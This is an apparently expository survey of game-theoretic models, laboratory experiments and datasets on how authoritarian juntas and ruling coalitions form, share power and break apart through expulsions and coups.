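In the {3, 4, 5} junta, any death leaves two rulers of unequal power, and the stronger expels the weaker. Among seven nearly equal rulers, one death leads to three expulsions. A stable junta that promotes a colonel to full membership must then expel someone, possibly the colonel. Rulers therefore have a reason to protect colleagues they dislike, and a junta can look settled for years and then break up after an event unrelated to politics, such as a heart attack.

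### Why a ruler may want less power

Ten has the most brigades in {3, 4, 5, 10} but ends up with nothing, and he would have done better with fewer. The table shows what happens to a fourth general who joins Three, Four and Five, depending on how many brigades he brings. It leaves out exact ties.

| Fourth general's brigades | Who survives | His share of the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | Three, Four and Five | Nothing |
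| Between 1 and 5 | Three, Four and the newcomer | From 13% to 42%, rising with his strength |
| Between 5 and 12 | Three, Four and Five | Nothing |
| More than 12 | The newcomer alone | Everything |

A newcomer with seven brigades would gain by disbanding half of them, provided the others could see him do it and he could not quickly raise them again. Polborn and Polborn cite an extension of the model by Fan (2019) in which rulers can destroy some of their own power to make their alliances credible. A general with 11 brigades could instead recruit two more and take everything. Under the model, either disarming or recruiting would serve him better than keeping the force he has.

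### Changes that reverse the result

Tullock's conjecture holds if the rulers are short-sighted. In any group of three or more, the weakest member has at most a third of the power, so the others can always expel him, and each of them immediately gets a larger share. Rulers who consider only that immediate gain will keep expelling people until two are left, and then the stronger will expel the weaker.

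One short-sighted member can be enough to break up the junta. If only Three fails to look ahead, Four can recruit him against Five and then expel him. If only Four is short-sighted, Five can use him against Three. Whether Five looks ahead makes no difference, because he is the stronger partner in any alliance he joins.

The result also changes if expelled rulers keep their votes. A dismissed general, for example, might keep the loyalty of his old brigades and bring them back in the next dispute. The threshold in {3, 4, 5} stays at more than six of the original 12 brigades, even after an expulsion. Three and Four can remove Five with their seven brigades, but afterwards Four has only four and cannot remove Three without Five's help. Five would probably demand a lot in return. The pair {3, 4} is now stable, and both partners prefer it to the trio because their shares rise to 43 and 57 per cent.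 Political scientists call this outcome the *minimum winning coalition*, which here means the group with the fewest brigades that can still outvote everyone else.

In the original model, Three is safe partly because an expelled member loses all his power. If Three helped Four expel Five, Three would have no protection from Four. If Five instead survived in exile with an army, Three could join the plot and still have some protection from Four.

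A stricter voting rule does not necessarily protect the members either. Suppose an expulsion requires more than two-thirds of the group's power. Four and Five have nine of the 12 brigades, which is enough to expel Three. Five would then hold only 56 per cent of the pair's power, too little to expel Four. Because the stricter rule would protect them from each other afterwards, Four and Five are willing to expel Three.

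### Known power, foresight and fixed weights

The generals in these examples can count one another's brigades, but real power is harder to measure. Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, notes that it can come from wealth, military might or political influence, and nobody knows in advance how much money will offset a regiment. The stability of {3, 4, 5} depends on Three knowing that he is weaker than Four. If he believes his brigades are better trained and that he would win the final contest, he will join the plot against Five, and the trio will collapse before he finds out whether he was right.

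A general may also hide some of his forces. If he appears to have five brigades but has eight, he can expel his two colleagues immediately, even though the five they knew about gave them no reason to fear him.

The model requires more foresight as the group grows. In a trio, each member only has to predict what his partner would do next. In a group of seven, a member invited to join four others has to work out that the resulting five would shrink to three, and whether he would be one of them. He also has to believe that everybody else has done the same calculation.

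The assumption that weights are fixed matters because victorious generals usually capture some of the loser's resources. Suppose Three and Four expel Five and take over his brigades. If they divide the brigades in proportion to their existing strength, Four remains stronger and will still expel Three. But if Three takes three of the captured brigades and Four takes two, each ends up with six and neither can expel the other. Each would then have half the benefits, more than he had in the trio. An alliance against Five is therefore attractive if they can arrange this division before either can seize the extra brigades for himself. Polborn and Polborn mention an older model by Niou and Ordeshook (1990), with partial transfers of resources, in which stability requires one member to control exactly half.

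Jandoc and Juarez (2017) study models in which the winners' power grows with their share of the prize and the losers may take part in later rounds. If Three and Four defeat Five in {3, 4, 5}, proportional growth alone would not keep the pair together, because the ratio of their strengths would stay the same. But it could make the pair harder for Five to challenge if Five returns.

Complete expulsion is a strong assumption. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) cite work by Newson and Trebbi (2018) arguing that "winner-take-all" is a misleading picture of authoritarian politics. In many regimes, no faction can defeat the others, and they coexist in a balance of power. Egorov and Sonin, who helped create the expulsion model, also warn readers not to mistake a convenient game for a description of an actual dictatorship.

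### When the stronger side can lose

In the model of 2006 to 2009, the side with more power always wins, so seven brigades beat five as surely as seventy would. Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University and Tigran Polborn of the University of Southern California drop this assumption for groups of three. If the attackers have total power a and the defenders have total power d, the attackers win with probability

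aᵅ / (aᵅ + dᵅ).

The parameter α measures how reliably the stronger side wins a fight. A side twice as strong as its enemy wins two-thirds of the time when α is 1, four-fifths when α is 2, and more than 99 per cent when α is 8.

Polborn and Polborn also let any ruler start a fight on his own, after which the third ruler can join either side or wait. In the earlier model, a general who wanted to expel someone first needed a majority, so a weak partner could keep the peace by refusing to join him. In this model, a war can start even if the weak partner refuses.

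In the basic version, two rulers can remain at peace only when α is exactly 1, which makes them indifferent between peace and fighting. Otherwise, one ruler attacks because his chance of winning is greater than his share of the peacetime benefits. This is the stronger ruler when α is above 1 and the weaker one when α is below 1.

Applying the formula to {3, 4, 5} shows how a previously stable trio can break down. The table gives each general's expected share of the benefits, taking into account the later fight between the survivors.

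| Course of events | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| α = 2: Four and Five attack Three | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| α = 8: Four attacks Five, and Three helps Four | 9% | 85% | 6% |
| α = 8: Four attacks Five, and Three stays out | 3% | 13% | 84% |

When α is 2, Four accepts an alliance with Five even though he expects Five to turn on him. Four is weaker, but his 39 per cent chance of winning the last fight makes the gamble slightly better for him than peace.

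When α is 8, Four would almost certainly lose to Five, so he no longer wants an alliance with Five. Three doesn't want to join Four against Five either, because Three's expected share would fall from 25 per cent to 9. But Four can attack Five without Three's agreement. Once he does, Three can expect 9 per cent if he helps Four and 3 per cent if he waits to fight the winner, who would probably be Five. Three therefore helps, and Four attacks because he can predict this.

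The two models differ in more than randomness. As α rises, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win a fight, just as in the earlier model, yet Polborn and Polborn find practically no stable trios once α is above 20. These trios break up because one member can start a fight that another cannot stay out of. The earlier argument assumed that a plot needs the weaker partner's consent, which is doubtful for men with their own troops.

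At intermediate values of α, the trios that survive tend to be those in which the two weaker rulers together are only just stronger than the strongest. Trios of nearly equal rulers do not survive at these values. None of the three wants to attack alone, but any two will agree to attack the third and risk fighting each other afterward. A ruler with more than half the power attacks whenever α is above 1.

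Polborn and Polborn also tend to overestimate how many cases are stable, because they assume that a ruler who declines to attack can expect lasting peace. In practice he may fear that somebody else will attack him next, which gives him another reason to attack first. They prove that more detailed rules about who may act, and in what order, cannot add any stable cases if each ruler has at least one certain opportunity to start a conflict.

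Polborn and Polborn's basic model leaves out the damage done by fighting and assumes that rulers are indifferent to risk. Most people would probably prefer a certain 45 per cent of the spoils to a 60 per cent chance of everything and a 40 per cent chance of ruin. Adding caution and destructive wars has an ambiguous effect on the stability of a trio. In one example, a trio with powers of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and α at 2.2 is stable when war destroys nothing. Polborn and Polborn then assume that fights destroy more of the prize when the two sides are evenly matched. The strongest ruler now attacks the weakest, because that fight destroys relatively little. The middle ruler stays out, because he knows that a war between the last two would be too destructive for either to start.

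Two rulers can therefore last if a war between them would ruin what they were fighting over. This is the main exception to the rule that unequal pairs collapse, and it depends on the rulers being unable to avoid that damage by striking quickly. The third ruler may be worse off because the other two are secure.

The paper covers only groups of three and keeps the winners' relative strength unchanged after each fight. Its historical examples, including the breakdown of Rome's Second Triumvirate, show that the model can produce familiar sequences of events, but not how often real triumvirates break down for these reasons.

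### Experiments on coalitions of three

Psychologists and sociologists studied alliances among three people long before these models. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of the *triad*, or group of three, in which each member wants to control the others and the stronger partner in an alliance controls the weaker. He predicted that if all three differ in strength and any two can defeat the third, the weakest member would be in the alliance, because the other two would both rather have a partner they could control.

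Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the theory in 1957. Thirty groups of three students played a board game in which each player had a numerical weight. Every throw of the die moved each player by the number thrown times his weight, so the heaviest player always won unless the others combined against him. Allies pooled their weights and agreed how to divide a prize of 100 points. Each group played six patterns of weights three times.

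The two weaker players allied in 59 of the 90 games when the weights were 4, 3 and 2. The strongest and weakest allied in 20, the two strongest allied in nine, and nobody allied in the other two. The weakest player joined an alliance in 79 games, as Caplow had predicted. When the weights were 4, 2 and 1, so that the strongest could beat the other two combined, most games ended without an alliance.

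In the 4–3–2 game, any two players could win together, so the player with 2 was worth as much to an ally as the player with 4. Players still preferred weak partners. More often than not, the other two left out the strongest player, whose position was somewhat like Ten's in the earlier example.

But the experiment's results are evidence about whom people choose as allies when betrayal is impossible, and do not test the theory of self-enforcing coalitions. The partners settled the division of the prize when they formed the alliance, and the game ended when they won. The player with 3 could not expel the player with 2 afterwards, so the player with 2 had nothing to fear from joining him. The three players also could not stay together and share the prize in proportion to their weights, which is the peaceful outcome in the later model.

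Experimenters later tested the expulsion model in the laboratory with three players, who had powers of 20, 35 and 45. A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition, and the others voted on it. If those in favour had more than half the power, the excluded player was eliminated and the game continued among the rest. A pair could stop and share the money in proportion to their power, or the stronger partner could use his majority to take it all.

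According to the model, all three players should stay together, as in {3, 4, 5}. In almost all the games, they did so less than half the time. The players with 35 and 45 tended to propose a two-player coalition, usually with the weakest player. About half of the players with 20 accepted such an offer, but nearly all accepted a proposal to keep all three.

A player with 20 might accept because he could end up with a larger share. He receives 20 per cent of the money if all three stay. In a pair with the player who has 35, he receives 36 per cent if his partner spares him and nothing otherwise, so the offer is worth taking if he thinks the chance of being spared is above 55 per cent. Acceptance is a mistake in the model because a selfish partner would never spare him, but people in laboratory experiments sometimes behave generously.

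As players gained experience, their behaviour moved closer to the prediction, and all three stayed together in a growing proportion of games. Raising the prize from $5 to $20 or $50 had a small effect in the same direction. This is the closest of these tests to the model, and it supports the idea that people can learn to distrust a stronger ally. It is weaker evidence that a real junta will behave as predicted, because a general who trusts the wrong partner may not get another chance and so has to learn from history or from what happened to his colleagues.

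In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) tested a related mechanism with groups of four. One player had more votes than each of the others but never a majority, and players had to form a coalition with a majority of the votes to win a prize. In some sessions, they made a binding agreement on the coalition and the division of the prize together. In others, they formed the coalition first and negotiated the division later, when members with more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes could take the whole prize.

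Suppose each weak player has two votes. If a strong player with four votes partners with one of them, he holds exactly two-thirds of their combined votes and still needs his partner's agreement. With five votes, he holds 71 per cent and can keep everything. The extra vote makes him a more dangerous partner but does not help him form a majority in the first place, since one weak partner was already enough.

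When agreements were binding, extra votes did not significantly change the strong player's chance of being in the winning group. When players divided the winnings later, he was still a popular partner as long as he could not dictate the split. When he could, the others chose him significantly less often, and his average earnings fell. The experiment tested the expulsion model only indirectly, because players did not fight or face repeated purges. But it did isolate the fear that keeps Three from joining Four, and it found that players acted on that fear.

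In some sessions, Ke and colleagues also let players make non-binding announcements, before choosing partners, of how they intended to divide the prize. The announcements did not remove the disadvantage of being too strong. A player who was too strong could promise a fair share but could not give up the votes that would let him break the promise.

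## Models of power-sharing between a ruler and allies who can revolt

In the expulsion models, the generals know exactly how strong their colleagues are, and nobody grows stronger between expulsions. Real dictators have often gained power gradually and partly in secret. A president who governs with four other generals might give a friend control of promotions, found a new guards regiment, or arrange to read the intelligence reports before anyone else. His colleagues would probably not risk a coup over any one of these steps, but after ten such steps they might no longer be able to stage a coup.

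Political scientists have modeled this slower conflict, in which one ruler faces allies who can revolt against him. The allies' main difficulty is holding him to a bargain when no court or police force stands above him. Written rules often fail to do this. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) cites a count in which about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions.

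### How a ruler can outgrow his allies

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models power-sharing as a contest between a dictator and his ruling coalition. Svolik develops the same argument in chapter 3 of his 2012 book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*.

In each round, the dictator first decides whether to take some power from his allies. They cannot see his choice, but they may notice suspicious signs, such as an unexplained dismissal or a budget that doesn't add up. These signs are more likely when he has taken power, but they also appear when he hasn't. The allies then decide whether to stage a coup, their only way to punish him. The more power he already holds, the more likely the coup is to fail.

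The allies' threat to revolt deters the ruler only if they sometimes carry it out on weak evidence. If they waited for proof, he could take whatever he could hide. So allies sometimes stage coups against rulers who have kept to the bargain, and some encroachments still go unpunished.

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the published model, illustrates this. Suppose the dictator encroaches in one round out of five, and a sign of encroachment appears in 60 per cent of the rounds in which he does and 10 per cent of the rounds in which he doesn't. When a sign appears, there is a 60 per cent chance that he has encroached. If the allies stage a coup after every sign, two in five of their coups will be against a dictator who hasn't encroached.

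Suppose also that a coup has an 80 per cent chance of success at first, and that each encroachment the dictator survives lowers that chance by 15 percentage points. The allies will act on a sign only if a coup has at least an even chance of success.

| Encroachments survived so far | Chance that a coup would succeed | Chance that the dictator survives his next encroachment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 52% |
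| 1 | 65% | 61% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 35% | 100%, because the allies no longer act |

A dictator who encroaches on the allies' power three times in a row has about a 22 per cent chance of surviving all three attempts, but one who does survive would be very safe. Svolik calls the period when the allies can still credibly threaten a coup *contested dictatorship* and the personal rule that follows *established dictatorship*. He argues that this process accounts for the large differences in how long dictators last and how much power they hold.

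Even a dictator who never encroaches loses power in 8 per cent of rounds, when a false sign of encroachment leads to a successful coup. That gives him a 19 per cent chance of lasting 20 rounds. The dictator who took power three times had slightly better odds. So the allies' readiness to act on weak evidence, which is supposed to restrain the dictator, can give him a reason to escape their control.

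On this account, unreliable signs of the ruler's conduct make conflict more likely, because they lead to mistaken coups and help a guilty ruler hide offences. Conflict would be rarer if the allies could see everything the ruler did, since they could punish real offences and ignore rumours. It stops altogether when the ruler becomes too strong to remove, because the allies have lost the struggle for power.

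The example treats the allies as one person, and it is unclear how their number would change the result. If there are twenty allies, each might leave the risk of confronting the dictator to the others, so that nobody acts. Two allies can less easily leave the risk to each other, and they can more easily compare suspicions in private. But the dictator can halve the opposition by arresting or bribing one of them.

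### What a council can do

Boix and Svolik argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that politburos, ruling councils and even legislatures help dictatorships survive by providing better information. This ought to reduce mistaken coups.

In one model, a ruler needs a certain share of the country's total power to govern, so he recruits just enough powerful allies to reach it and promises them part of the government's revenue. In a crisis there is no revenue to divide, but only the ruler knows whether there is a crisis. Allies who receive nothing can't tell whether the treasury is empty or the ruler has kept the money. If they always accepted a crisis as an excuse, he would claim one every year, so they have to consider rebelling even when the crisis is real.

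A rebellion is credible only if enough allies might join it. Suppose governing takes 60 per cent of the total power. People outside the coalition hold the other 40 per cent, so a rebel coalition needs allies with another 20. If the ruler himself holds 10 per cent, his allies hold 50, and two-fifths of them would have to defect. If he holds 30 per cent, two-thirds would have to defect, and at 40 per cent the rebels would need every ally. In general, if κ is the share needed to govern and λ is the ruler's own share, the proportion of allies who must defect is

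ρ = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

Each ally has a slightly different estimate of what a challenger would give him. He rebels if his estimate is higher than ρ(b + r), where b is what the ruler pays him and r is the punishment for joining a failed rebellion. The ruler can therefore discourage rebellion by paying allies more, punishing failed rebels more harshly, or becoming so strong that a rebellion would succeed only if nearly all the allies joined.

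Allies who can inspect the accounts through a council know how much money is in the treasury. They have no reason to rebel when it is empty, and the ruler cannot falsely claim that it is. They also notice if he stops calling meetings or closes the books.

Boix and Svolik calculate how much a ruler must care about the future before he will keep his promise. Let A be the total share of revenue he pays to his allies in good times, π the chance of good times, and φ the chance that a rebellion by unpaid allies succeeds. His discount factor δ must be at least

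A / [A + φ(π − A)] without a council, and

A / [A + πφ(1 − A)] with one.

The table applies these formulas to an invented case in which half of all periods are good and the allies receive 40 per cent of the revenue.

| Chance that a rebellion by unpaid allies succeeds | Lowest δ at which the ruler pays, without a council | Lowest δ with a council | What a ruler with δ = 0.9 does |
|---|---|---|---|
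| 50% | 0.89 | 0.73 | Pays in either case |
| 25% | 0.94 | 0.84 | Pays only if there is a council |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.93 | Cheats in either case |

Without a council, the allies in the top row overthrow the ruler in a quarter of all periods, always by mistake during a real crisis. A council prevents these rebellions. In the bottom row, the council may still meet and its figures may still be accurate, but the allies can do little if they learn that the ruler is robbing them. Boix and Svolik cite Stalin's Politburo, which kept its formal rules while he made decisions with whomever he chose to invite.

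Elite conflict is therefore rarer when the allies can verify the ruler's claims and are strong enough to punish him, and more frequent when crises are common and the accounts are secret. If the ruler gains too much power, the bargain collapses with or without a council. The allies then stay only until someone makes a better offer, so Boix and Svolik expect frequent changes of leader unless the ruler is strong enough to govern alone.

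Mexico is Boix and Svolik's main example of success. The country had more than 50 presidents in the first four decades after independence in 1821. After a national ruling party appeared in 1929, presidents began to leave on schedule every six years, and violent transfers of power ended. In a wider statistical comparison, they also find that dictators with such institutions last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns. It is hard to tell how much the institutions contribute, because according to their theory, councils survive only where the allies are already strong.

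*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) describes a model by the economist Roger Myerson that gives another explanation of why councils help. In the model, a ruler needs agents to defend him but is tempted not to pay them afterwards. If the agents regularly meet in a court or parliament, they all learn when he has cheated one of them and can punish him together. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations of this kind decide whether people risk their lives in a rebellion. They put more weight on who holds power and what each side can offer.

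The disagreement matters less for very small groups. Three generals can coordinate without a council, but they may still not know what the president does with the secret police, so a council would be useful to them mainly for what it revealed about him.

### Sharing money and sharing the means to defend it

Meng and colleagues count a deal as power-sharing only if breaking it would hurt the ruler. A president who pays each of the other four generals a million dollars a month is sharing only money, unless they also keep command of their corps and can retaliate if the payments stop.

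By this standard, the supporters in selectorate theory receive only what Meng and colleagues call a pure spoils transfer, because their rewards in one round give them no way to stop the leader from dropping them in the next. Saudi Arabia's public-sector jobs are a real example. Citizens receive good salaries in return for staying out of political organisations, but they gain no power over the royal family.

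In some countries, institutions can enforce power-sharing. After 1688, the English Parliament granted the Crown money for only a year at a time, so a king who stopped consulting it soon had trouble paying for his government. Courts can also restrain a dictator who could in principle ignore them, because open contempt for the law frightens investors and damages his claim to legitimacy.

However, these methods work best where a country already has strong institutions. A ruler's promise to obey a council is believable if he would lose a great deal by breaking it. Where institutions are weak, he loses very little by filling the council with his friends or no longer calling it to meet. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22. Very strong institutions can also deter a ruler from sharing power, because a small concession may give his rivals enough influence to demand larger ones.

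Meng and colleagues report that parties which existed before a regime took power tend to have their own base and can constrain the leader, whereas parties founded by a sitting president are usually his personal instruments. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a party makes the ruler's promises believable if it really controls access to political posts and its members expect it to last. When officials expect to get posts through the party, they have less reason to plot against the ruler.

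When institutions are too weak to enforce power-sharing, allies need force of their own. A dictator may appoint a colleague as minister of defence instead of keeping the post himself, which lets that colleague deal directly with senior officers and credibly threaten a coup if the dictator tries to remove him. A peace agreement may let former rebels keep their weapons. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that such bargains are easier with a professional army, because its commanders can credibly promise to support a dictator who shares power with the officer corps and threaten to remove one who doesn't.

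### Why armed allies are dangerous

An ally can use the same troops to defend his position or to seize the ruler's. Meng and colleagues call this the *threat-enhancing effect* of power-sharing. In Chad, for example, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the country's three main warring groups. Before their armies had merged, the defence minister used his troops to attack the government, and by 1982 he had won.

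*The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) models why the danger of arming an ally can prevent a bargain that both sides want. In a simplified example, a president and one ally compete for revenue of 100, and a fight would destroy 20. Without troops, the ally would win 30 per cent of the time, so he can expect 24 from fighting and the president can expect 56. If the president gives him an army corps, his chance of winning rises to 70 per cent. The ally can then expect 56 from a fight and will accept no less, which leaves the president with at most 44. The president does better by keeping the corps and fighting, since he can then expect 56.

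Both men would prefer a peaceful division of 65 for the president and 35 for the ally. A promise of the 35 isn't enough, because an unarmed ally can't make the president keep paying. Giving the ally the corps doesn't work either, because he can't credibly promise to use it only in self-defence. Most of the theories described so far concern the ruler's broken promises, but here the ally has a commitment problem too.

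Paine finds that delay can cause conflict too. An ally who expects to receive a command next year may accept a small bribe now and wait. But the ruler is then tempted to put off sharing power for another year, and the ally is tempted to revolt rather than wait. For some parameter values, neither side behaves predictably, and revolts break out in some periods but not others.

Giving the ally troops sometimes brings peace. In an extension of the model, the ruler occasionally gets a chance to cancel the deal, and he gets fewer chances when the ally is better armed. Whether this helps depends on how much the weapons help the ally defend himself and how much they help him attack. A garrison in a distant mountain province may protect its commander without threatening the capital, while a tank regiment outside the palace protects its commander but also threatens the capital. The Kurdish forces in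 northern Iraq made it harder for Baghdad to break its promises of autonomy, as Meng and colleagues note, but they also allowed the region to break away in practice when the central government was weak.

Naming an heir can prevent a fight after the ruler dies, but it also gives one ally a following and a reason to remove the ruler early.

Evidence is divided on whether sharing power is safer overall. In *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma*, Paine (2019) shows that among African ethnic groups since 1945, those with cabinet posts or similar positions were 2.2 times as likely to carry out a successful coup as excluded groups. But dictatorships that excluded ethnic groups making up at least a quarter of the population had armed conflict in 30 per cent of years, compared with 15 per cent for broader regimes. The countries compared may differ in many other ways, so these figures don't show what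 would have happened if a particular ruler had let his rivals in.

Scholars of postcolonial Africa disagree about whether sharing power prevents coups. Philip Roessler thinks rulers can rarely make believable promises, so bringing a rival into government mostly puts him in a better position to attack. Anne Meng argues that some concessions prevent the ruler from accumulating power, and that rivals who can count on their future share have little reason to attempt a coup. Meng and colleagues consider it an open question when such promises are believable.

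In one model of power-sharing, a peaceful deal requires three conditions. The allies must be able to punish a ruler who refuses to share, they must be willing to leave him alone if he does share, and he must think the deal is worth what he gives up. Cameroon's first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, lacked broad support when he took office and had to share power to prevent a coup. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast took office as the father of his country's independence, and his colleagues had little they could threaten him with.

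A dictator who mainly wants to enjoy his wealth may refuse a deal that would keep him safe, although people often assume that dictators put survival first. In one of Paine's models, a ruler could guarantee his survival by giving away enough power, but he prefers to keep the money as long as he can and accept a fight later. Elite conflict can therefore break out even when everybody understands the situation and a safe bargain exists.

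### A threat from the population

Fear of the population may also unite rulers and their allies. Dan Slater gives the best-known version of this argument in *Ordering Power* (2010), a study of seven Southeast Asian countries. In Malaysia and Singapore, urban unrest and ethnic conflict convinced officials, business owners and much of the middle class that disorder would return unless they supported a strong state. They accepted higher taxes and tighter political control in return for safety. Slater calls this a *protection pact* and contrasts it with coalitions that depend on patronage, which last only while the ruler can keep paying. Elites in the Philippines, who saw the main rebellion as rural and manageable, were less willing to unite behind the state.

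Older work on armies reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that a greater threat from the population raises the risk of a coup. A ruler who faces a dangerous population needs an army strong enough to defend him, but such an army can also overthrow him. Political scientists call this the *guardianship dilemma*.

R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev challenged that reasoning in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). They pointed out that in earlier models the enemy disappears once the generals take over. But generals who overthrow a president during a revolution still have to defeat the revolution, perhaps with an army that the coup has divided. A severe threat therefore makes the presidency less attractive to seize and should make the generals more loyal. McMahon and Slantchev argued that disloyalty comes mainly from disagreement about how serious the threat is. A general who thinks the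 danger is slight has less reason to remain loyal than the president supposes.

McMahon and Slantchev also assume that the elites would get nothing if the population took power. Paine drops this assumption and finds that much depends on how well the elites would do under the new government, which he calls their *affinity* with the masses.

In his 2019 model, a dictator decides whether to bring an elite into government, and then offers it a share of the revenue. The elite can accept or fight. The population is more likely to take over if the dictator and the elite are divided. A coup therefore weakens the government against the population, but it also separates the elite from the dictator, so the elite may keep something if the population wins.

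The table uses a hypothetical case in which a coup would succeed 60 per cent of the time, fighting would destroy a fifth of the revenue, and unity would reduce the risk of a popular takeover by 70 per cent. Each entry is the smallest share of revenue that would keep the elite loyal.

| What the elite would keep under a popular government, compared with a successful coup | No threat from the population | 50% chance of a takeover if elites are divided | 90% chance |
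|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 28% | 7% |
| 70% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Everything | 48% | 56% | 66% |

As the threat from below grows, the ruler can offer less to an elite that would lose everything under the new government, which fits Slater's argument, but must offer more to an elite that would do well under it. The dividing line in this example is 70 per cent because unity reduces the danger by that much. If unity made little difference, a threat from below would strengthen loyalty only among elites who could expect almost nothing from the new government.

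Paine uses Malaysia, where business elites expected to fare badly under the communists, and white-ruled South Africa as cases where low affinity went with a long-lasting regime. In Egypt in 2011, the generals expected to do reasonably well after a change of government and sided with the protesters against President Mubarak. A regime can still fall when affinity is low, because a strong enough population can defeat a united elite.

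The risk of a coup also depends on whether the dictator shares power with the elite. When the population is weak, he may leave the elite out of government, and in the model people outside the government can rebel but cannot stage a coup. As the threat from the population grows, he brings the elite in for protection, and the risk of a coup jumps. If the elite has low affinity with the masses, the risk falls again as the threat grows further. If the elite has very high affinity with them, he may decide that satisfying it would require giving up too much, and exclude it when he most needs help.

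*Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies* (Dorsch and Maarek, 2015) models a ruler who answers to both the elite and the population. The more he extracts from the economy on the elite's behalf, the more likely a popular revolt becomes. Fear of revolt might then restrain the elite's demands, but each member would probably prefer that the others demand less.

In a very small ruling group, affinity may vary from person to person. If crowds surround the palace, a police chief who has spent years torturing dissidents has a strong reason to stand by the president. A popular army commander might arrest both of them and join the new government. The same protest could therefore unite most of the group and turn its strongest member against the rest.

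### Needing the population and fearing it

These arguments depend on what the population could do to the ruler. Meng and colleagues distinguish revolt from *exit*, in which people withdraw their work, money or presence. Exit can give people leverage over a ruler without threatening his life. Medieval merchants could hide their wealth from a king's tax collectors, so some monarchs offered towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes. The American colonies were worthless to their owners without settlers, who could refuse to move there, so the owners let settlers elect assemblies.

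A ruler can fear a revolt by people whose work he doesn't need. The ruler of an oil state, for example, may get most of his revenue from a few wells and still worry about a crowd in the capital. He may also need specialist engineers without fearing them, because they have no weapons and could simply emigrate. If he replaced his workers with machines, he would no longer need them, but they could still revolt, and unemployment might make them more inclined to. He would stop fearing them only if he also had police or soldiers who could reliably defeat them.

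In protection pacts and in Paine's model, allies cooperate because they fear the population, so they are more likely to fall out when the population becomes harmless than when it only becomes less useful. If the elite has nothing to gain from a popular government, removing a 90 per cent threat raises the share of revenue needed to keep the elite loyal from 7 per cent to 48 per cent.

The ruler might refuse to share power with his allies. He would no longer need a united elite to hold off a popular uprising, so he could exclude them from government before they had a chance to stage a coup. If they still had troops, they could fight him as rebels.

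## Statistics on how authoritarian rulers lose power

Several groups of political scientists have recorded how the rulers of modern states lost office. In their data, dictators who were forced out were usually removed by people from their own government.

### Who removes autocrats

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He excludes natural deaths and changes that followed the rules, such as an election, a hereditary succession or a vote by a ruling body. Of the 303 leaders whose manner of removal he could establish, 205 were removed by members of the dictator's inner circle, government or security forces, and only 32 by popular uprisings.

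Svolik calls every forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, he includes the 1964 removal of Nikita Khrushchev by his colleagues, although the Communist Party's Central Committee formally approved replacing him with Leonid Brezhnev.

Archigos, a dataset of political leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, allows a rough comparison. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza explain that they looked for the person who actually exercised power in each country, even if somebody else held the title. They call an exit irregular if it broke explicit rules or established conventions. Of 3,025 spells in office, 577 ended irregularly, and another 72 ended when a foreign state deposed the leader. They also recorded who was responsible for the 501 of these exits that took place after 1918.

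| Who or what removed the leader | Svolik: autocrats, 1946–2008 | Archigos: all leaders, 1919–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 205 (68%) | 334 (67%) |
| Popular uprising or protest | 32 (11%) | 31 (6%) |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 (10%) | No separate category |
| Rebel forces | No separate category | 54 (11%) |
| Assassination | 20 (7%) | 24 (5%) |
| Foreign state | 16 (5%) | 45 (9%) |
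| Other | None | 13 (3%) |

The Archigos figure for insiders is the sum of removals by the military (260), removals by other government actors (42), and power struggles within a military government whose junta or council stayed in place (32).

The two totals for insiders are almost identical, but they are not independent, because the datasets cover many of the same events. Archigos also includes democracies, so some of its 334 cases are coups against elected governments. Dorsch and Maarek used the same data but looked only at autocracies and excluded foreign interventions. They found that 75 per cent of the remaining irregular changes were coups in which the elite replaced one autocrat with another.

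These percentages leave out rulers who died in office or left according to the rules, so they are not a dictator's overall chance of falling to a coup. They also group removals by who carried them out, not by why they happened. In Egypt in 2013 and Burkina Faso in 2014, for example, the army removed the president after huge protests. Dorsch and Maarek argue that elites sometimes remove an unpopular leader to calm unrest without conceding democracy. They find that more intense unrest makes a coup more likely in sub-Saharan Africa, using a statistical method meant to rule out other factors that could cause both unrest and coups.

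If they are right, some of the conflict inside ruling groups depends on the population being able to threaten them. AI police that made protest hopeless would remove that reason for a coup, but would not stop a general who simply wanted the president's job.

### When the ruler falls but the regime survives

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) separates the fall of a leader from the fall of his regime in a dataset of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group its leaders come from and who can influence them. When extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak took over from within Sadat's inner circle and the regime continued. If officers from one ethnic group overthrow a military government dominated by another, the dataset records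 a new regime, even though soldiers still govern.

By this definition, about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that collapsed gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. The average leader lasted about seven years before being ousted, roughly half as long as the average regime.

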